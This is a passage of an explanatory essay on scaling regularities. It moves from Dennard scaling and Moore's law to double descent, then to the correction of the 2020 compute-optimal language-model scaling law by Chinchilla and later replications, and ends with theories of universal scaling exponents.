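Unlike the Titius–Bode rule, Dennard scaling had a known mechanism. Computer chips are built from transistors, electrical switches in which a voltage on a gate turns a current on or off. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers divide every length and voltage in a transistor by the same factor k, the electric fields inside stay the same, and the smaller transistor works much like the larger one.

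A transistor's switching power is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Shrinking the transistor's dimensions by a factor of k divides C by k and V² by k², while the shorter distances allow f to rise by a factor of k. The transistor's power and area therefore both fall by a factor of k², so the power per square millimetre does not change. With k = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds about twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and gets no hotter.

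The calculation leaves out leakage, the small current that flows even when a transistor is off. At room temperature, leakage grows tenfold each time the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, falls by roughly 0.06 to 0.1 volts. The thermal energy of the electrons sets the lower figure, so shrinking the transistor does not change it. But engineers had to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage to keep the transistors fast. At 0.1 volts per tenfold increase, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 volts multiplies leakage by 100.

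For decades leakage was too small to matter. By about 2005 it accounted for a substantial part of a chip's power, and supply voltages stopped falling at around one volt. If V is constant and f rises by k, shrinking a transistor no longer reduces its power, so each generation with k = 1.4 doubles the power per square millimetre. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead. In 2011 researchers projected that 50 to 80 percent of the circuitry on 8-nanometre chips might have to stay switched off at any given time.

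Knowing the mechanism behind a regularity is useful partly because it helps people identify which neglected quantity to watch. Dennard's group had pointed out in 1974 that the current below the threshold voltage does not scale like the transistor's other properties. Engineers could therefore measure leakage in each generation of chips and estimate when it would become a problem. Bode had nothing comparable to measure as astronomers looked beyond Uranus.

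### Moore's law

People often confuse Dennard scaling with Moore's law, which is a trend over time. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, which gives a 32-fold increase over ten years instead of about 1,000-fold.

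A popular later version of Moore's law referred to computing performance, which was reasonable while smaller transistors were also faster. After Dennard scaling ended, transistor counts kept rising but single-processor speed improved much more slowly, so the version about transistor counts held up better.

Even that version of Moore's law depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's H100 processor, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two pieces that work as one. The increase is 2.6-fold per processor but only 1.3-fold per piece of silicon. Both measures are legitimate, but anyone who chooses between them afterwards can easily conclude that the law still holds. Companies also used Moore's law as a target when planning their investments, so it lasted as long as it did partly because they worked hard to meet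 it.

### The U-shaped error curve

The third regularity concerns how large a statistical model should be. If we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, its average squared error on new cases is the sum of the noise in the data, the square of the bias and the variance. The bias is the gap between the models' average prediction and the truth. The variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another.

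A model with too few parameters cannot represent the real pattern, so its bias is high. Adding parameters reduces the bias but lets the model fit accidental features of its training data, so the variance rises. Error on new data therefore falls and then rises as the model grows, in a U-shaped curve. Textbooks concluded that a model with no error on its training data would usually do badly on new data.

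Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues explained this in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) by extending the error curve to larger models. In one experiment, they trained models on 10,000 images to recognise handwritten digits. Each model computed a fixed set of random features of an image and learned only how much weight to give each feature. If several sets of weights fitted the training data perfectly, the procedure chose the set whose weights were smallest overall.

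With fewer than 10,000 features, the error on new images followed the familiar U-shaped curve. At 10,000, the model had just enough features to fit every training image, but it was useless at classifying new ones. With more features, the error fell again and eventually dropped below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent. They found a similar curve in a small neural network trained on 4,000 images. Its error peaked near 40,000 parameters, as they expected, because each of the 4,000 images had ten possible answers.

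Their explanation is that a model at the peak has essentially one way to fit the data, however contorted, while a larger model has many ways, and the training procedure can pick a smoother one. When they fitted curves through ten points to illustrate this, the scaled size of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve was visibly smoother.

### When the second descent appears

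Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the effect in modern networks. They deliberately mislabelled 15 percent of a set of training images, then trained an image classifier at many widths, up to the standard 64, for 4,000 passes through the data. Error on new images peaked where the networks could only just fit the training set. Adding training data or wrong labels, which makes the set harder to fit, moved the peak towards larger networks. This shift is better evidence for the explanation than the shape of one curve, because the explanation predicts its direction.

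Because of the peak, more training data can also make a model worse. In a translation task, some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the larger set was closer to the most they could fit.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derived double descent mathematically for linear regression. Let g be the number of features divided by the number of data points, and let s² be the variance of the noise. In the simplest case, with many independent features of equal importance, noise adds s²·g/(1 − g) to the error when g is below 1 and s²/(g − 1) when it is above. This added error is s² at g = 0.5, 9s² at 0.9, 10s² at 1.1 and s² again at 2. But the model also captures less of the true signal as g rises above 1, so the second descent does not always reach a lower error than the first.

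Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, can also remove the peak. So can early stopping, which ends training when performance on separate data stops improving, although Nakkiran and colleagues found an exception. Statisticians commonly used such methods or worked with a small fixed set of features, so they had little occasion to see what happened beyond the peak. The U-shaped curve was right for models too small to fit their data exactly, but its users had rarely stated that condition. Evidence of double descent was available about three decades before the phenomenon became famous, according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025).

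Double descent also holds only under certain conditions. With enough wrong labels, the error of some networks starts rising again as they become very wide. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that double descent is generally absent from scaling studies of language models, and suggests regularisation as a reason. The amount of data probably matters too. Hoffmann and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, far more than it could be expected to fit exactly, so it was probably well below the size at which error peaks.

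## How loss falls with compute: the 2020 law and its correction

The U-shaped error curve was a textbook rule for decades before its missing condition became widely known. A rule for choosing the size of a language model, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, lasted only two years before DeepMind researchers replaced it. Several groups have since trained small models to find out why the 2020 rule was wrong, and we now know much of the reason.

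### From data to compute

Researchers were fitting power laws to deep learning results before 2020. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) tested six network designs from machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Each was trained on increasingly large samples of its data, spanning two to three orders of magnitude, with a search for the best model size at each step. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas most earlier theory predicted −0.5 or −1. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of −0.5, and about 20,000 times as much with −0.07.

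Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the error without changing the exponent, but the exponent varied with how they ran the experiment. In translation, two networks of fixed size gave exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, with an error floor that reflected their limited capacity. When the researchers instead chose the best network size for each amount of data, the exponent was −0.128. The task and data were the same, so the exponent depends on the training procedure as well as the task.

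Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied transformers over a much wider range, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and from 22 million training tokens of web text to 23 billion. When only the number of parameters, N, limited performance, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, so doubling the size of a model lowered its loss by 5 percent. The exponents were −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

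Kaplan and colleagues used the word "universality" for patterns they found in overfitting and in training curves, and compared their relations to the ideal gas law, which ignores most details of the molecules. But they acknowledged that they didn't know which results would carry over from language to other kinds of data, and warned that without a theory of the corrections to their laws, it was difficult to tell when to trust the laws.

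Kaplan and colleagues' most influential result was that developers should spend most of any increase in compute on larger models, since "big models may be more important than big data." Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a larger model only by giving it less data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, which leaves the data growing only as C^0.27.

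Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their laws had to fail. If data grow that slowly, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss predicted for that amount of data. The two predictions cross at roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten. They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away, but within two years DeepMind had trained its Gopher model with more than half that much compute.

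### Three estimates near one half

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways. In one of them, they trained models of many sizes for four different lengths each and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute C. The best size grew as C^0.50.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes at each. At a given budget, a very small model has too little capacity and a very large one sees too little data, so loss is lowest at a size in between. Across the nine budgets, this best size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.49.

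Finally, they fitted the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b to all the runs and derived the best split from it. When C is fixed, making the model 1 percent larger means using about 1 percent less data. This lowers the size term by a percent of its value and raises the data term by b percent of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel:

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

Substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best N is proportional to C^(b/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, the exponent is one half. The fitted values gave an exponent of 0.46.

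The choice between 0.73 and 0.50 matters more as budgets grow. Suppose a developer first trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. This is close to the best split that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for that budget, and the 2020 formula gives a model less than twice as large. The table shows what happens if the developer scales up from there with each exponent.

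| Compute | Parameters, 2020 rule | Tokens, 2020 rule | Parameters, 2022 rule | Tokens, 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| 100 times more | 29 billion | 69 billion | 10 billion | 200 billion |
| 10,000 times more | 830 billion | 240 billion | 100 billion | 2 trillion |

With 100 times more compute, the 2020 rule gives a model almost three times as large as the 2022 rule does, with about a third of the data. Under the 2020 rule, the number of tokens per parameter falls from 20 to 2.4, and then to 0.3 in the last row, while under the 2022 rule it stays at 20.

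### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The three methods implied that the best model for the same compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in 4. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

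This is good evidence, because the prediction came before the result and a fourfold difference in size is large. The experiment was not perfectly controlled, though, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens, and a different mix of the same data sources. It was also trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. Comparing two large models can show that 70 billion parameters are better than 280 billion at this budget, but it can't distinguish an exponent of 0.50 from one of 0.46.

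### What pushed the exponent up

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 law's error to the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 experiments used one long schedule for every model, which they said made short training look less effective than it was. Experiments don't support this explanation, though it is plausible and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar one.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approximately reproduced the 2020 result and then changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The exponents below come from one of their two data sets, and the other gave similar values.

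| Procedure | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their counts of parameters and compute, so they missed about 10 percent of the computation in the larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest. Suppose the best model size grows 10-fold when compute grows 100-fold, which is an exponent of 0.5. If the counts miss 90 percent of the smallest model's parameters and compute but none of the largest model's, the recorded size grows 100-fold and the recorded compute 1,000-fold, so the exponent appears to be 0.67.

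The warm-up is the first part of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for models of every size. The smallest models should have trained on about that many tokens or fewer in total, so they had to train longer than was otherwise best to get past the warm-up. This inflated the data requirement at small compute budgets, which made the requirement seem to grow very slowly as compute grew.

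Kaplan and colleagues also used about 524,000 tokens for each parameter update, so the best small models received only a few hundred updates. They corrected for this afterwards with a formula, which reduced their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues instead tuned the number of tokens per update, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size.

Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the tuned models gave an exponent of 0.50 without any learning-rate decay. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right about the exponent but mostly wrong about why the earlier one differed. A badly matched schedule raises the loss but hardly changes which model size is best.

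Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of the same conclusion by calculation. They used the 2022 formula to work out what relation would appear over the 2020 range of model sizes without counting embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The result was only approximately a power law, with a best-fit exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were left out.

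Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out because doing so put networks of different depths on one line, which made the relation between loss and size much cleaner. But leaving them out also biased the relation between size and compute.

The episode resembles the fluid measurements that gave β = 0.35. Porian and colleagues point out that all the problems they found fade as models grow. Corrections to scaling fade in much the same way near a critical point. Physicists eventually had a theory that specified the form of those corrections, but nobody had such a theory for language models in 2020.

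The corrected exponent extrapolates well. Porian and colleagues extended their tuned fit about 23,000-fold in compute, to Chinchilla's budget, and it predicted an optimal model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters. The 15 percent is only a rough measure of the fit's error, because nobody knows that 70 billion was exactly the best size. The Chinchilla team chose it from the top of their estimated range, partly for practical reasons.

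### A narrow interval and a different fit

The 2022 paper also had a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. They dropped five outliers and refitted the formula to the remaining 240. The table applies the original and refitted constants to Chinchilla.

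| Part of Chinchilla's loss | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term, A/N^a | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term, B/D^b | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by only 2 percent, but the two sets of constants divide the loss quite differently. Unlimited data would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.16 under the published constants, but by less than half as much under the refitted ones, because the refitted floor is higher.

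Part of the difference comes from rounding. The paper gives b as 0.28, while a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. For a typical run, the rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent.

The other cause was a fault in the fitting procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and the original study probably had fewer than 500. One of its lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. To estimate the uncertainty, the team had repeated the fit on random samples of the runs, but the program barely moved from its starting values each time, so the answers agreed closely and the interval came out too narrow.

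The refit gives an exponent of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.02, which agrees with the 0.50 and 0.49 from the other methods. It also implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, the ratio DeepMind used, whereas the original constants imply about 70. The replication therefore strengthens the case for growing model size and data together, but it also gives reason to be wary of trusting the exact values of any of the five constants. The reconstructed data are imprecise, since the colours give each loss only to within about 0.01. The formula also fits badly for the five excluded runs, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

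### Hundreds of settings for each tiny model

Surveys of fitting practice had found that laws based on models below about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that this is mainly because of how researchers tune such models. They fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models of 67 and 134 million, and tested it at 268 million. At each scale they tried many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best.

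With 4 configurations per scale, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clear but predicted the larger models poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Every fit was tested against the best results from the whole search.

Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 percent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The chance that at least one of four random configurations is that good is about 28 percent for the smaller model and 73 percent for the larger. Light tuning therefore distorts the slope by making small models look worse than they are. With 64 tries, the chance for the smaller model rises above 99 percent, but an accurate fit requires getting closer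 to the best loss than 0.1 bits per character.

This supports the last step in the explanation by Porian and colleagues, where tuning took the exponent to 0.50. Lourie and colleagues found that all six ways of counting parameters they tried, with and without the embeddings and the last layer, gave a reasonable law. This can be true alongside the 2024 results, despite the apparent conflict, because Lourie and colleagues judged each count by how well the formula fitted the loss, while the 2024 papers were about how the best model size grows with compute. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, either way of counting gave a usable power law, yet the exponents were 0.49 and 0.74. A developer can probably use either count to predict the loss within the tested range, but the choice of count matters when deciding the size of a much larger model.

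The same distinction explains the disagreement about learning-rate decay. The decay hardly affected the best split in 2024, but in the 2026 experiments it cut the squared error of the loss predictions on the test models by 98 percent.

Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. This affected a comparison of two transformer designs, one with a layer that rescales the signals before each main operation and one with that layer after it. Rescaling before worked better throughout the tested range. The fitted curves predicted that rescaling after would win at larger scales if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if the two shared one, and the small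 models could not be used to test which assumption was right.

The reasoning can also become circular. Lourie and colleagues suggest that if a scaling law fails to appear, something is probably wrong with the settings, the model or the code. This advice helps find bugs, but a researcher who always follows it will never find a counterexample. Testing predictions on larger models kept out of the fit, as in the 268-million-parameter test, partly protects against this. The scope conditions should also include the tuning, because the law describes the best loss that a thorough search can find, and a model trained with ordinary settings may have a much higher loss.

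### What remained, and what the error cost

The power-law form survived these corrections, although it now applies to the reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted straight lines with no floor, and Porian and colleagues found that two errors had helped keep the line for compute straight. Poor tuning made the loss of small models too high, and leaving out the last layer made their compute too low, so the errors nearly cancelled. With both corrected, the loss curve bends towards a floor, and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of about −0.1, twice the 2020 value. The corrections overturned the exponent of 0.73 but not the advice to stop training well before the loss levels off.

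That exponent influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and of several later models. Developers kept adding parameters while training on roughly 300 billion tokens. The last column below shows the estimated fraction of its training compute that each model would have needed to reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens. These estimates use the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

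| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute needed with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | about 60% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | about 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | about 35% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | about 100% |

These estimates are rough, because the models had different training data and the constants come from models with at most about 16 billion parameters. The figure for Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG is the least certain, because the model's ratio is close to the range where the formula fits badly. The runs in that range had unusually high losses, so the real waste may have been greater.

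Oversized models also take more computation to run. Gopher needs about four times as much as Chinchilla for every token it produces. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, which doesn't include the computation needed to run the model afterward. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, developers now train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, accepting less efficient training in return for a model that takes less computation to run.

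## Whether language models share one set of exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss has exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 0.35 and 0.37. All four numbers are close to one third. This could be a coincidence, or it could result from the training text or from how transformers learn.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the exponent comes from how transformers learn. It proposes that current language models form a universality class with fixed exponents, in which changing the data or the architecture changes only the coefficients. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the exponent from the text and expects it to differ between data sets. It also uses the term "universality class", but for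 a set of architectures that share whatever exponent a given data set produces. Both papers therefore expect architectural details to have little effect on the exponents, but they disagree about whether the data affects them.

Liu and Gore's formula is

L = E + k₁/τ^(1/3) + k₂/width + k₃/depth

where E is the irreducible loss, τ is training time, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are coefficients. Time here means the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, so a step with a higher learning rate counts for more. Each of the three terms has its own mechanism.

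### Training time and softmax

A language model computes a score for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the scores are widely spread, nearly all the probability goes to one token.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied a one-layer network that learns to match the probabilities produced by another network. The spread (standard deviation) of the learner's scores, s, starts near zero, which makes the predictions almost uniform, and has to grow to match a peaked target.

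Suppose that the learner already ranks the tokens correctly and only needs to increase s. Once s is large, the loss is substantial only in cases where the two highest scores are nearly tied. The share of such cases shrinks as 1/s, so the average loss does too. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which scales as 1/s². As a result, s grows as the cube root of time τ, and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

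The argument works only while s is large but still much smaller than the spread of the target's scores. In the experiments, the loss fell roughly exponentially for flat targets and as a power law for peaked ones. The exponent stayed near one third when the researchers added layers, put power-law structure into the data or trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits.

Text is probably peaked enough for this to apply. If scores followed a bell curve, they would need a spread of at least 6.9 to make the next token as predictable as it is in web text, which is above the spread of around 4.6 where the power law should begin. In Pythia, a family of public models with saved copies from many stages of training, the loss above a fitted floor fell with exponents close to one third. A second family, OLMo, gave similar results.

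However, the spread of Pythia's scores grew at about the predicted rate at first, then stopped growing while the loss kept falling with the same exponent. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to changes in the direction of the weights. They saw something similar in their small network but could not derive the exponent for it, so their derivation covers only part of the loss curve.

### Width and superposition

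A transformer's width is the number of values in the vector that each layer passes to the next, usually a few thousand at most. The vocabulary alone has tens of thousands of tokens, so the vectors for different tokens and concepts cannot all be at right angles to one another. The network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and the features interfere with one another.

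When many vectors share a space with w dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/w. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference from these overlaps accounts for the part of the loss that depends on width. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial data with up to 10,240 features, and varied both the amount of superposition and how quickly the features' frequencies fell from the most common to the rarest.

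With little superposition, a network represented roughly the w most common features and ignored the others, so its loss was the total frequency of the ignored features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−p, with p above 1, this total falls as w^−(p−1), so the exponent comes directly from the data. Most earlier theories of scaling laws similarly hold that models learn common patterns before rare ones, and that the loss follows a power law because the frequencies of the patterns do.

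With strong superposition, the exponent was about 1 for every p up to 1.5 and about 2(p − 1) beyond that. Token frequencies in text have p close to 1, well inside the range where the exponent doesn't depend on p. The change at p = 1.5 gives the theory a known boundary, which is one of the things physicists expect of a universality class. The researchers found this boundary by experiment and could explain the behaviour on either side of it, but not the boundary itself.

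A fit to four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, gave a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to 1, but the fit attributed all the loss from limited model size to width, even though wider models are usually deeper too.

### Depth and averaging

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the vector it receives. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, suggest that most layers make noisy attempts at much the same correction. If the errors are independent, averaging over twice as many layers halves the mean squared error, so the loss falls as 1/depth. Layers could also act as successive small steps along a smooth path, but in that case the loss of their toy network fell as 1/depth³ once training had converged.

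In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the vector by similar small amounts for 99.6 percent of tokens. Across models, the change per layer was roughly inversely proportional to depth, and neighbouring layers' updates had little in common. This looks more like averaging than a smooth path, though the researchers acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

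Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the data affect the depth exponent in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*. Their networks had to find the two examples most similar to a query and average their labels. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, normally uses softmax. With softmax attention, the loss above its plateau fell roughly as 1/depth for every data distribution they tried. Without softmax, the loss stopped falling after one or two layers on this task, and on an easier task it fell with an exponent that depended on the data.

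These results support the idea that softmax makes exponents less sensitive to data. They are weaker evidence that layers in real models average their errors, because the main network was built to output an average of its layers' predictions, though versions closer to a standard transformer showed similar signs of the 1/depth law.

### From three exponents to one for compute

The three laws together imply a law for compute. A transformer has about 12 × width² × depth parameters, so making it 1 percent wider with the same number of parameters requires reducing its depth by about 2 percent. This lowers the width term by about 1 percent and raises the depth term by about 2 percent. At the best shape these changes cancel, so the width term is twice as large as the depth term. The best ratio of width to depth is therefore the same for models of every size. Width and depth both grow as N^(1/3),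 where N is the number of parameters, and the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3).

If training time is proportional to the number of training tokens, D, the loss from limited training falls as D^(−1/3). The two exponents are equal, so the best N and the best D both grow as the square root of compute, C. The reducible loss then falls as

(C^(1/2))^(−1/3) = C^(−1/6)

Halving the reducible loss would take 64 times as much compute, whatever the data and the design.

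Inferring the data exponent from the time exponent is less certain than the algebra. Developers usually increase the batch size (the number of tokens per update) as they train on more data, but raise the learning rate only roughly in proportion to its square root. Time then grows more slowly than data. If the batch size grew as D^0.4, for example, time would grow as D^0.8 and the data exponent would be 0.27 instead of 0.33. Liu and Gore regard the law for time as fundamental and the law for data as an approximate consequence, so a data exponent somewhat below one third would not refute the law for time.

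### Fits to three families of models

Liu and Gore tested their formula on Pythia, on the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and on Farseer, a set of models from a 2025 scaling study. Their main fits fix the exponents at the theoretical values and adjust only the coefficients and the floor. Such a fit can look good even if the exponents are somewhat wrong. The table shows their results when the exponents could vary.

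| Models | Points left out | Exponent for time or data | Exponents for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | | 0.333 | width 1, depth 1, parameters 0.333 |
| Pythia, four models | First one or two checkpoints of each | 0.31 to 0.37 | |
| Chinchilla | 10 of 245 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | 80 of 404 | 0.349 ± 0.009 | parameters 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The time and data exponents agree well with one third. The exponents for width in Chinchilla and for parameters in Farseer are two to three standard errors too low, and the depth exponent is too uncertain to rule out much. Pythia provides almost no evidence about width and depth, because that fit left out the two smallest models and estimated three constants from the remaining six.

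The formula should hold only for large, well-trained models, which is a reason to leave points out, but the theory does not specify how much training is enough. For Chinchilla, Liu and Gore tried removing between 0 and 40 of the points with the least data and chose the number that gave the smallest average error in the fitted constants. For Farseer, they used the same method to choose how many of the points with the highest losses to remove. They therefore used the data both to help decide where the law applies and as evidence for it.

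The choice of points probably affects the fitted exponents more than the quoted errors suggest. Liu and colleagues had fitted the same formula, with free exponents, to about 200 of the Chinchilla points and found a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01, a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 and a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. The two data exponents differ by four times the error quoted for either one.

Liu and Gore also report that the lowest loss at each compute budget follows C^(−1/6) in both Chinchilla and Farseer. However, they located each minimum using a curve with exponents fixed at one third, so this is not an independent test. Porian and colleagues' corrected experiments gave a compute exponent of only about 0.1 for the reducible loss. This is some evidence against a shared exponent of 0.167, but it is not decisive because their models were small and they estimated the loss floor by fitting.

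If the exponents are fixed, any improvement has to come from the coefficients, which Liu and Gore want researchers to study instead. The coefficients are also not well known yet. Their Chinchilla fit with separate terms for width and depth implies that the best ratio is 36 tokens per parameter, while their fit with a single term for model size implies about 24. The ratio depends on the cube of one coefficient divided by another, so small errors in the coefficients cause large errors in the ratio.

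### Exponents calculated from text

Cagnetta and colleagues start from two statistics of a text. The first is the uncertainty about the next token given the n tokens before it. This uncertainty falls towards a limit as n grows, and the excess over the limit is proportional to n^−u. The second is the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart, which is proportional to n^−r.

A model can learn to use a token n places back only if its training data reveal the correlation. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2). The real correlation stands out when n^−r is larger than this, so the longest usable context is about P^(1/(2r)) tokens. Substituting that length into n^−u gives the excess uncertainty:

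reducible loss ∝ P^(−u/(2r))

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the available context well, so that context length is the limiting factor. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss at each length approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell. They expect shallow networks and simple counting methods to violate this assumption.

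They measured both statistics in TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers on samples of different sizes and tuned the training separately for each. The last column gives 95 percent intervals from the first eight points of each learning curve.

| Text | u | r | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
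|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

This result is impressive because no constant in the prediction comes from fitting the overall learning curves. The measured exponents also differ between the two texts, as the theory requires. On TinyStories, the exponent drifts down when the fit includes larger samples. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this once the usable context approaches the longest context the model accepts.

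The theory also predicts that the curves of loss against amount of data for different context lengths will coincide when the data is rescaled by n^(2r) and the loss by n^−u, and for most of the models they did. The exception was a network modelled on Meta's Llama and trained on TinyStories. Its curves coincided best with r between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured range, although its overall exponent still agreed with the prediction.

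A prediction with "no free parameters" can still depend on judgement in measuring its inputs. Counting cannot measure the uncertainty after long contexts, because most long sequences never repeat, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated u from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave consistent values. For WikiText, though, the central value of u is based on only three points, and r is estimated only from distances of up to 32 tokens because the correlations have a different slope beyond that. The usable context in all the experiments was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current commercial models accept more than 100,000.

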